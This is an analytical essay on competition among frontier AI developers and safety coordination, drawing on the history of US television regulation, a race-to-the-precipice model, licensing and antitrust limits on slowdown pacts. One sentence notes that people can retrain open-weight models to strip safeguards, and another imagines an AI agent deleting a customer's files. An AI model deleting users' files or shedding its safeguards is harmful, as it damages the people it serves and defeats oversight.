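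Merger review can at most keep the number of developers from falling. Blocking a merger preserves competition only if the smaller company can survive alone. The FCC let a cinema chain take over ABC in 1953 because the network might not have survived alone, and the takeover helped it last. An authority reviewing the purchase of a struggling AI developer would face the same choice, but the most likely buyers already make models, whereas ABC's new owner did not run a competing network.

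### What competition authorities have done

Authorities began looking at AI soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The CMA asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, and the European Commission asked for views on competition in generative AI a month later. The Commission also examined the Microsoft partnership, and in May 2025 its chief competition economist called for possible action to prevent harm from large technology companies' investments in AI. According to Barnett, whose account runs to the end of 2025, inquiries into such partnerships had stopped at an early stage or may still have been under way.

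In 2026 the CMA was also investigating whether Microsoft had "strategic market status" in business software, which would allow the regulator to set rules for its conduct. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) reports that AI was among the main issues in the responses to that investigation. In July the CMA began a separate consumer inquiry into whether Microsoft misled customers when it added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365 and raised the price. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the inquiry concerned whether Microsoft had obscured a cheaper plan.

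The British cases most resemble the problem that television's access rule addressed, because Microsoft controls a route to customers that other AI companies want to use. If the CMA made it easy to replace Copilot with a competitor's assistant, existing developers could reach more customers. Whether the market would then support another leading developer would depend on which assistants those customers chose.

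The US FTC was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 over possible harm to users, not over how the companies treat competitors (Deutscher, 2026).

### Acting early or waiting

Goldstein and Salib advise doing "nothing, at least for now" about market power in AI. They mainly object to regulation that lets one company dominate while the government sets its prices and quality. Such regulation would require officials to choose which improvements to pursue, when even leading researchers disagree about the way forward. Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make large bets and accept that most will fail.

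This is a strong argument against rules that set prices and quality, but not against the other rules, because separation and equal terms would leave companies free to choose their own research. Goldstein and Salib also do not answer the argument about foreclosure, because they consider only the market for models and set aside companies that operate at several layers.

Barnett addresses the classic objection that a monopolist in one layer can already take all the available profit there. Suppose customers will pay at most $100 for an AI application, and everything except cloud computing costs $60. A cloud monopolist can charge $40 without owning a model developer. If it bought one and raised the model's price too, the application would cost more than $100 and customers would stop buying. On this view, the cloud company must have some other reason for investing in a developer, such as lower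 costs. Posner made much the same argument about networks and rerun rights.

Barnett accepts exceptions to the objection, especially when a company raises the costs of a rival that is at least as efficient. In the 1990s, for example, Microsoft included its own web browser in Windows at no extra charge and made it harder for Netscape, an early browser, to reach users. Barnett wants evidence of this kind of harm before regulators act. Besanson's model supports part of his case, because a developer that can charge enough for access has little reason to damage the rivals who pay for it.

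Narechania and Sitaraman reply that by the time the evidence is clear, the leading companies may be too powerful to regulate. American courts have also made such cases hard to win. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that AT&T charged rival internet providers high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply, holding that AT&T had no duty to deal with them. Besanson estimates that antitrust cases take five to ten years. In that time, a follower could lose its investors even if it eventually won.

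Stucke and Ezrachi report in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that many competition officials admitted to them that their agencies had missed or underestimated the forces that made Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft so powerful. They argue that keeping a market open to newcomers is much easier than reopening it. Barnett notes that Nokia and BlackBerry lost their lead in mobile phones within a few years of the iPhone's arrival in 2007. But Apple and Google have led that market ever since, so a sudden change of leader does not necessarily leave more competitors.

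The history of television regulation gives some support both to acting early and to waiting. The FCC's 1952 channel plan had to work around only 108 stations, but moving them all to UHF was already too disruptive, which suggests acting before companies have made large investments. But rules can also be hard to remove. FCC staff recommended ending the fin-syn rules in 1980, and the rules lasted another 15 years because the studios that benefited from them had influence too. Delay does the most harm when changes are hard to reverse, such as a merger between leading developers or contracts that commit most of the available chips for years, so authorities have good reason to review those early. They can measure differences in service quality before acting, since customers can often switch and a regulator can correct the problem later.

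## How television regulated itself while three networks dominated

Competition authorities also act against agreements between rivals, even those meant to serve the public. American television companies had such an agreement from 1952 to 1982. The Television Code, issued by their trade association, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), limited advertising time and programme content. All three networks and most stations subscribed to it.

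### What the Code covered

Broadcasters had tried to regulate themselves before, and failed when hundreds of stations had to agree. In 1926 the federal government lost its power to assign radio frequencies, and stations began moving to whatever wavelength they liked. MacCarthy (1995), in *Broadcast Self-Regulation*, recounts that the NAB asked all 536 stations to promise to keep to their old wavelengths and hours. Only 150 did, while about five new stations opened every week, and the confusion lasted until Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927. The number of stations was only part of the problem, since keeping the promise would have put some of them out of business.

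Broadcasters drafted the Television Code under the threat of legislation. In May 1951 Senator William Benton proposed a national board to report each year on how well broadcasters served the public. The NAB, which had already set up a committee on programme standards, started drafting a code in July. The NAB, then called the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, published the first edition as *The Television Code* (1952), which took effect on 1 March 1952.

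The Code gave guidance on news, religion, politics and education. It barred "excessively violent" material and any mention of the kidnapping of children, and it told broadcasters not to make violence or illicit sex attractive or to leave out the punishment that followed. Its advertising rules were more exact. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982) reprints the limits from the 1981 edition, which covered commercials and most promotional announcements:

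| | Network affiliates | Independent stations |
|---|---|---|
| Prime time | 9.5 minutes an hour, plus 30 seconds for promotions | 14 minutes an hour |
| Children's programmes, weekends | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Children's programmes, weekdays | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| All other times | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |

Other rules limited how often a station could interrupt a programme and how many commercials it could run in a row. An advertiser also could not promote two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds.

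In 1978, over 65 per cent of commercial stations subscribed to the Television Code, and they accounted for about 85 per cent of all viewing, according to Judge Greene's first ruling in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), the case that ended the code's advertising limits. Over 93 per cent of network affiliates in the 50 largest markets subscribed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (1979).

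### Why a weak penalty was enough

An NAB office called the Code Authority enforced the rules with about $770,000 a year. It checked stations' programme logs for one or two five-day periods a year. Stations and networks took in more than $6.8 billion from advertising in 1977, so enforcement cost them roughly 11 cents for every $1,000 of revenue. If the NAB suspended a station for breaking the rules, the station lost only the right to display a "Seal of Good Practice" on the air.

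Most subscribers complied anyway. The Code Authority's director, Stockton Helffrich, told the FCC that stations did not want a reputation for "bucking what appears to be a good system". Advertisers mattered more than this concern for reputation. The NAB told the Federal Trade Commission that national advertisers had to follow the Code to get their commercials onto the networks. They were unlikely to make a second version for stations outside the Code, so the three networks' rules also influenced what other stations broadcast.

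The Code was weakest where compliance would have been expensive. Cigarette commercials brought in about a tenth of broadcast advertising revenue in the 1960s, and MacCarthy blames this for the NAB's failure to restrict them. Congress then banned them.

### What the advertising limits were worth

Limits on commercials pleased viewers, but they could also raise the price of advertising. Suppose three networks each sell ten minutes an hour at $100,000 a minute, and every extra minute on the market lowers the price by $5,000.

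| | Price per minute | Revenue of network A | Revenue of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sell ten minutes | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Only A sells eleven | $95,000 | $1,045,000 | $950,000 |
| All three sell eleven | $85,000 | $935,000 | $935,000 |

Each network gains by adding a minute of advertising if the others do not, but all three lose if they all add one. An agreement to stop at ten minutes protects them from that loss.

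Such an agreement is easier to keep among a few large firms. If thirty channels sold one minute each in the same market, a channel that added a minute would earn $190,000 instead of $100,000. Its $90,000 gain is twice network A's $45,000, because the lower price reduces its revenue on only one other minute instead of ten. Violations are also harder to detect among thirty channels than among three.

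The NAB knew that its advertising limits affected revenue. In 1963 its staff wrote that a proposed reduction in prime-time advertising offered "obvious revenue opportunities for all". NAB officials swore that they had adopted the standards only to protect viewers from too much advertising. In *Television Program Quality and Restrictions on the Number of Commercials*, Beales, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, later modelled the NAB as the manager of a cartel.

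Two facts suggest that the Code was more than a cartel. When the FCC proposed in 1963 to make the advertising limits binding on every station, the NAB fought the plan, although a cartel should welcome a law that forces outsiders to comply. Some stations evidently wanted to stay free to exceed the limits. Judge Greene also saw no evidence that every subscriber had sold all the time the Code allowed, and a limit that a station does not reach cannot raise that station's prices. The Code probably served both the firms and the public, and the networks had the most to gain because they sold the most expensive time.

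### The family viewing hour

The Code's most ambitious content rule came from the government. The fullest account is Ferguson (1976), the opinion of the federal judge who tried a lawsuit over the rule, *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC*.

In mid-1974 congressional committees told the FCC to report by the end of the year on how it was protecting children from violence and obscenity on television. The FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, doubted that the Constitution allowed the agency to regulate such programmes, so he put pressure on the networks. In an October speech he warned broadcasters that the government might act if self-regulation failed. On 22 November he met the heads of all three networks in his office and urged them to show unsuitable programmes only later in the evening. He also suggested that the FCC might add questions about sex and violence to the forms stations filed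 to renew their licences. An NBC executive described these remarks in notes as "not very veiled threats".

CBS's president, Arthur Taylor, agreed that there was a problem but refused to commit CBS alone. When CBS had once replaced some of its children's shows with more worthwhile ones, independent stations picked up the old shows and children switched to those stations. On 30 December 1974 CBS therefore proposed an amendment to the Code, which the NAB would enforce on every subscriber. NBC and ABC announced similar policies within days but did not want the NAB judging their programmes. Their representatives still opposed enforcement on 28 January 1975. A week later, with the FCC's report to Congress almost due, both voted for it.

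The NAB's television board adopted the rule on 8 April. It reserved the networks' first hour of evening entertainment and the hour before it, 7 to 9 p.m. in the east, for programmes suitable for a family audience. A CBS vice-president who took part thought most of the board would have voted against it in a secret ballot.

This agreement was possible largely because there were only three networks. Wiley could bring together everyone whose consent he needed, and each network could see what the other two were doing. ABC's representative said ABC would not move its police series *The Rookies* unless CBS moved *All in the Family*. But any one network could have blocked the amendment, because the NAB would not have adopted a rule that one of the three refused to follow.

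Groups outside those meetings had less say. Nicholas Johnson, a former FCC commissioner who then led a citizens' group, asked Wiley to let the public observe them, and Wiley refused. Independent stations thought the networks were attacking them. The rule covered the independents' most important hours but left affiliates free to show rough programmes between 4 and 6 p.m., when millions of children were watching. The board's only concession was to exempt programmes the independents had already contracted to show.

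Nobody had defined "family viewing" precisely, so enforcing it meant arguing over particular words. In September 1975 ABC had to persuade the Code Authority that "hell" and "damn" were acceptable in one of its films. Limits on advertising were easier to check, because anyone with a station's log could count the minutes. In *Self-Regulation and the Media*, Campbell (1999) lists measurable standards among five factors that may determine whether self-regulation succeeds, and concludes that it rarely lives up to the claims made for it.

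Writers, directors, actors and producers sued the FCC, the networks and the NAB. On 4 November 1976 Judge Ferguson ruled that Wiley's threats violated the First Amendment, and that the networks and the NAB had violated it too by giving up broadcasters' independent judgement. He left each broadcaster free to keep the family hour. The networks insisted that the idea was Taylor's, but their own memos and the sudden change in NBC's and ABC's votes support the judge's finding that none of them would have adopted the policy without Wiley's pressure.

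An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1979, holding that the FCC should have considered the dispute first, according to Lexplug's *Writers Guild of America v. American Broadcasting*. Ferguson had rejected that approach because the FCC would have been judging its own chairman.

### The antitrust suit

The Justice Department's complaint against the NAB is dated 14 June 1979, though the judge gave the date as 14 July in a later memorandum. The complaint challenged only the advertising rules. The government argued that limits on commercial time were illegal in themselves, as price-fixing is, and that it therefore did not need to prove any effect on prices.

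On 3 March 1982 Judge Greene accepted this argument for one rule, the ban on advertising two products in a short commercial. An advertiser who wanted to show two products together had to buy 60 seconds instead of 30, which could cost over $100,000 more on a popular network programme. The rule hurt small companies most, because it kept them from using part of a successful product's commercial to introduce a new one.

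He would not rule on the limits on advertising minutes without a trial. Broadcasting was unusual because the government licensed a limited number of stations and expected them not to carry too many commercials, so stations might have sold the same amount of advertising time without the Code. The government could have tested this by comparing the advertising prices of stations that subscribed to the Code with those of other stations, but the case never reached trial.

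The NAB also argued that the limits served the public by preventing excessive advertising. Greene answered that this would not matter even if true, because Congress had decided that competition was in the public interest and only Congress could make exceptions. The same principle would apply to agreements among AI developers.

The two sides filed a settlement on 16 July, and Greene approved it on 23 November 1982. It barred the NAB for ten years from restricting the amount, length or placement of television commercials, or the number of products in each. Individual broadcasters could still set their own limits, and they could jointly ask Congress or the FCC for rules. Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, asked the judge to keep the limits for children's programmes. Greene expressed sympathy but refused, because broadcasters could not jointly restrict advertising even for a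 good purpose (*United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters*, 1982).

No court ever ruled that the limits on advertising minutes were illegal, and the settlement left the programme rules alone, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) had explained. The NAB gave up the whole Code anyway. Wicks's *The Effect of Market Structure, Profitability and Organization Size on Commercialization, Clutter* (1989) dates this to 1982, but it must have happened at the very end of that year or soon afterwards, because NZPA's *U.S. removes restriction on adverts*, a press report published three days after the settlement, still described the end of the remaining limits as a possibility.

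The NAB's president, Edward Fritts, called the public the loser, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (3)* (1982). But the NAB could have kept its programme rules. It probably dropped them partly because the Code had always been, in part, a way to keep the government away, and the FCC was becoming less inclined to regulate. The FCC deregulated commercial television in 1984.

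### What competition changed

The Code covered broadcasters and never applied to cable channels, but cable did not end it. Stations that subscribed to the Code still had about 85 per cent of viewing in 1978, a year before the government sued, and the networks had lost only a small part of their audience by 1982.

Without the lawsuit, competition would still have weakened the Code, but more slowly. By 2000–01 broadcast stations of all kinds had 50.3 per cent of viewing. If subscribers had kept 85 per cent of the broadcast audience, the Code would have covered about 43 per cent of all viewing (0.85 × 50.3). Subscribers would then have faced the problem CBS had with children's shows, but with dozens of channels competing for their audience.

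The networks had their own standards departments, which reviewed programmes before broadcast and outlasted the Code. In 1974, CBS's department had no written rules and relied on its staff's experience. The networks later cut these departments. Competition explains the cuts better than the antitrust case, which concerned only advertising. Cable channels could show material that the networks would not, and the networks were also short of money by then. The 1976 ruling let the networks keep the family hour, and the Code's other content rules lasted another six years, although Time (2015) called the ruling a victory for television ratings.

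The evidence on advertising time is clearer but covers a later period. During the lawsuit, the NAB predicted that commercials would increase without the Code, while the government expected competition from cable and videotape to restrain them. Levy and colleagues found that prime-time advertising on the largest networks rose by 16 per cent during the 1990s, which favours the NAB's prediction. But the end of the Code may not have caused the increase, because the FCC had also relaxed its own rules and the networks were trying to replace revenue they had lost as viewers left.

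Campaigners for limits on children's advertising turned to Congress, which Greene's reasoning implied was their only route to an industry-wide rule. In 1989 the House Subcommittee on Telecommunications and Finance held a hearing, *Children's Television*, on a bill to make the FCC restore those limits.

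## What more frontier developers would mean for safety coordination

The Television Code worked largely because there were only three networks, whose heads could all meet in one regulator's office. Safety coordination in AI means agreement among developers or governments on testing, limits or the pace of development, and a way of keeping to it. So far it has also involved only a few companies. If those companies lost their position as the networks did, customers would probably get lower prices and more choice. The effect on safety is harder to judge, because having more frontier developers would change several things at once.

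### More parties, shorter leads and models nobody can recall

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the executives crowded around a single White House table and sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord has no legal force (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

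A voluntary agreement depends on each company trusting all the others, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of companies:

pairs = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Three developers form 3 pairs, six form 15 and twelve form 66. Counting pairs exaggerates how much harder coordination becomes, because a safety agreement needs only the developers close enough to the frontier to profit from the others' restraint, but it does need nearly all of them. CBS, for example, refused to clean up its children's programmes alone because viewers had already shown that they would switch to another station.

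More developers can also shorten the leader's lead. A developer four months ahead can spend up to four months on extra testing and still release first. If a newcomer catches up, the leader can't delay at all without losing first place. Developers a year behind don't shorten the lead, however many there are, because it depends only on the company in second place.

A model is hardest to control after its developer publishes the weights. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, Anthropic could switch them off because they ran on computers it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because other people may already have copies, which they can train further to remove the safeguards. Vipra and Korinek list abuse by malicious actors as a drawback of open models, although they also think such models ease concerns about concentration.

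It takes only one developer to publish. If each of k developers with a dangerous model has probability q of releasing its parameters, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 20 per cent, the chance is 49 per cent for three developers and 89 per cent for ten. The developers' choices are not independent, since they watch each other and some answer to the same governments, but the chance still rises with the number of developers. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so frontier companies that hold back a dangerous ability may not delay its spread for long if others keep publishing.

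### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the standard argument that more developers mean more danger. It models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

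A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team's skill ranges from 0 to μ, and dropping all precautions adds 1 to its score, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. At μ = 1, a team with no skill and no precautions ties with the most skilled team if that team takes full precautions. At μ = 5, dropping all precautions makes up only a fifth of the largest possible skill gap.

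Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

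s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

At μ = 1 and e = 0.5, teams in a two-team race choose the maximum safety level of 1, while teams in a five-team race choose only 0.4, which means a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

If each team knows its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. If every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up:

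s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

On average the lead is μ ÷ (n + 1), so it shrinks from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster at e = 0.5:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent | 60 per cent | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
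| Their own capability | 56 per cent | 72 per cent | 3.0 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| Every team's capability | 42 per cent | 67 per cent | 10 per cent | 22 per cent |

More teams lower the danger only if each team knows just its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. The risk by then is down to about 5 per cent, so adding teams helps only in races that are already fairly safe.

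The model also implies that knowing more about capabilities raises the risk. The risk is lowest when nobody knows anyone's capability, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to take chances. This complicates proposals that rely on openness between developers. Public tests already show roughly where each company's released models stand, so today's race probably most resembles the last row of the table, although unreleased models leave some uncertainty. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

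### Whether the assumptions fit

In the model, the effect of the number of teams (n) depends on the enmity between them (e). When nobody knows anyone's capability, safety depends on e × n, so halving enmity exactly offsets doubling the number of teams. At e = 0.1 and μ = 1, even ten teams take full precautions. Whether having ten frontier developers instead of three matters therefore depends heavily on how much each would lose if another finished first.

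That loss would be enormous if the first powerful AI gave its owner a permanent advantage, as the paper assumes. It is much smaller in an ordinary market, where a company that falls behind can regain the lead. So far the AI industry has looked more like an ordinary market. But if AI speeds up AI research enough for one company to gain a permanent lead, the paper's assumption becomes more realistic.

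Another assumption is that safety only slows a team down. A reader commenting under *ai arms race* on the web forum LessWrong objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. A business will not buy an AI agent that deletes its files. This gives developers a reason to prevent failures that customers notice, but much less reason to prevent rare catastrophes or misuse that harms people who are not customers.

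The race also has only one round. A company that cuts corners over many years risks accidents, lawsuits and the loss of its best staff, any of which could outweigh its gains. Caution should therefore be the better strategy more often in a long race than in a short one.

Finally, the model has no government, and another suggestion on the same forum was to add a regulator. If a regulator could hold every team to a minimum safety level m, the risk could never exceed 1 − m, however many teams took part. At m = 0.9, it would be at most 10 per cent. The number of developers would then matter much less than whether the regulator could enforce the minimum on all of them.

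### The dangers of having only a few

Even a few developers can race, and only a single team has no reason to hurry. In the model, at e = 1 and μ = 0.5, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 75 per cent with two teams and 90 per cent with five.

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) argues that concentration can make the race between AI developers worse, because companies that expect one winner to take most of the market have a strong incentive to release quickly and understate the risks they find. It proposes sending each question to whichever specialised model suits it best, with independent "judge" models rating them all. Some of the researchers work for Martian, which builds such systems, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The incentive is still plausible, but having many specialised models would not remove it for whichever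 company was building the most capable general model.

A recent criticism of a leading developer makes a similar point. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also note that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. The signers include both safety researchers and people who want faster AI progress, but their complaint concerns one of the few companies that coordination would have to rely on.

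In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's strategy with the theory of a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to avoid losing recruits and customers. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says this usually makes those companies much more interested in the practice, but he offers no outside evidence. The theory supports having at least a few developers, because a monopolist would have nobody to copy and would not fear losing staff to a more careful rival.

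Concentrated power is a danger in itself. Akimitsu summarises work by the economist Luigi Zingales on a loop in which market power gives a company the means and motive to gain political power, which it then uses to protect its market position. A company whose AI did much of an economy's work would have more means and motive than most. Vipra and Korinek write that if many industries rely on one model, a single flaw could affect all of them at once.

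Having several developers also makes it less likely that everyone misses a danger. If each group independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw in a model, the chance that at least one of five groups notices it is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). The chance that somebody publishes a dangerous model follows the same formula, so having more developers makes it more likely that somebody raises an alarm, but also that somebody ignores it.

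However, the groups that look for flaws don't have to be competing to build frontier models. Academic researchers can study open-weight models that are a few months behind the frontier, and auditors can examine closed models if the developers give them access. Much of the benefit of outside scrutiny is therefore available without more frontier developers, as long as outsiders get enough access.

### What happened when companies tried to slow down in 2026

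In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. Most of the people whose agreement mattered were able to agree publicly within days, which would have been much harder with a dozen leading companies.

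Agreement among executives did not produce a law. Their warnings met resistance in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told an interviewer that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

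On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers the announcement, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

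Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, that delaying Anthropic's large training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6 per cent of the delay. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the postponement. Research and smaller experiments continue during the delay, so Anthropic can still make progress on the methods the run will use.

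Waiting periods do better in the same model. They bar a company from using a new frontier model to help build the next one until a set time has passed. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law requiring perhaps 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
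| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures are medians of wide ranges, and they depend on the rule holding throughout the period of rapid progress. The longer wait also depends on the rule starting in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement.

We can learn more from the estimates about the kind of measure than about the number of companies. Even a complete agreement among the leaders would have gained very little time if it had covered only large training runs. But the number of companies does affect how long a leader can delay without losing its lead. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead. If several rivals had been only a few weeks behind, Anthropic would probably have lost first place.

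Lifland and Amodei also disagree about China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If Lifland is right about the time needed, the number of American developers is secondary, because even a single American company could not slow down for that long without an agreement with China.

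### Licensing as a limit and as a shield

A government that licenses frontier models can bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement. Because one authority makes the decision, even twelve developers wouldn't have to reach a bargain or trust each other, though they would have to trust the licensing body.

Amodei's proposed law comes close to such a system. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block both the release and the internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

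According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would bend regulation to its own advantage. Noah (2026), who supports regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. The FCC's limits on cable give the worry some historical support, because they were meant to preserve local television service but also protected the profits of existing stations.

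Different parts of Amodei's plan would favour different companies. The cost of testing, audits and embedded evaluators, like flat fees for training data, would burden newcomers most. An illustrative $20 million a year is 0.03 per cent of revenue for a leader with $65 billion and 40 per cent for a newcomer with $50 million. A waiting period would mainly delay the company with the strongest model, giving followers time to catch up. An established company that only wanted to shut out competitors would have little reason to propose one.

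Exempting developers below a certain size would protect small newcomers from the fixed costs, as the 15-hour threshold in the fin-syn rules protected Fox. The exemption would have to end before a developer's models became dangerous, so a newcomer would face the full cost just as it approached the frontier. A safety rule can't avoid this, but the government could pay for the testing.

The United States already has something like licensing, though no law establishes it. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Commerce Department acted against Mythos and Fable that same month, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model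 Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. According to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026), AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation called this ad hoc crackdown worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

These events are more encouraging about how quickly a government can enforce a limit than about how it chooses one. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November. A newcomer cannot prepare for a standard it cannot read, while a large developer can send lawyers to Washington to ask about it. Secret criteria may therefore protect the leaders more than strict published ones would. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to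 avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing risk is so immature, but would still let the government block models, because the alternative is to trust each company to judge its own.

In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would need only a simplified licence. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

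If China adopts the draft, its government will be able to legally stop a developer from publishing a model. The simplified licence suggests that it does not intend to do this often. The exemption for public technology also makes practical sense, since a licence cannot undo the release of open weights. An American licensing system would cover only part of the problem as long as most of the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies. If both governments licensed models, they could in principle agree on what neither would allow, however many developers each country had. The White House has taken a small step in that direction by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

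### When rivals may agree to be careful

Companies that can't wait for governments may want to make their own agreement, but competition law limits what they can promise each other. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

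A decision that a company makes alone is not an agreement, so Anthropic could delay its own training run without breaking section 1. That supports Sacks's question about permission, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that does not, which is why companies want to promise each other that they will slow down.

Companies can fairly easily defend joint work on testing methods, or shared warnings about a newly discovered danger, because each remains free to compete. A promise not to release better models before a certain date is much riskier under antitrust law because it restricts what customers can buy, as a cartel does, and safety may not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether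 competition itself was bad for safety. Judge Greene responded similarly when the television industry defended its advertising limits.

Safety coordination has already drawn an antitrust suit against AI companies. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products and seeking an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver of antitrust law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint does not allege that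 the safety concerns are fake.

AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

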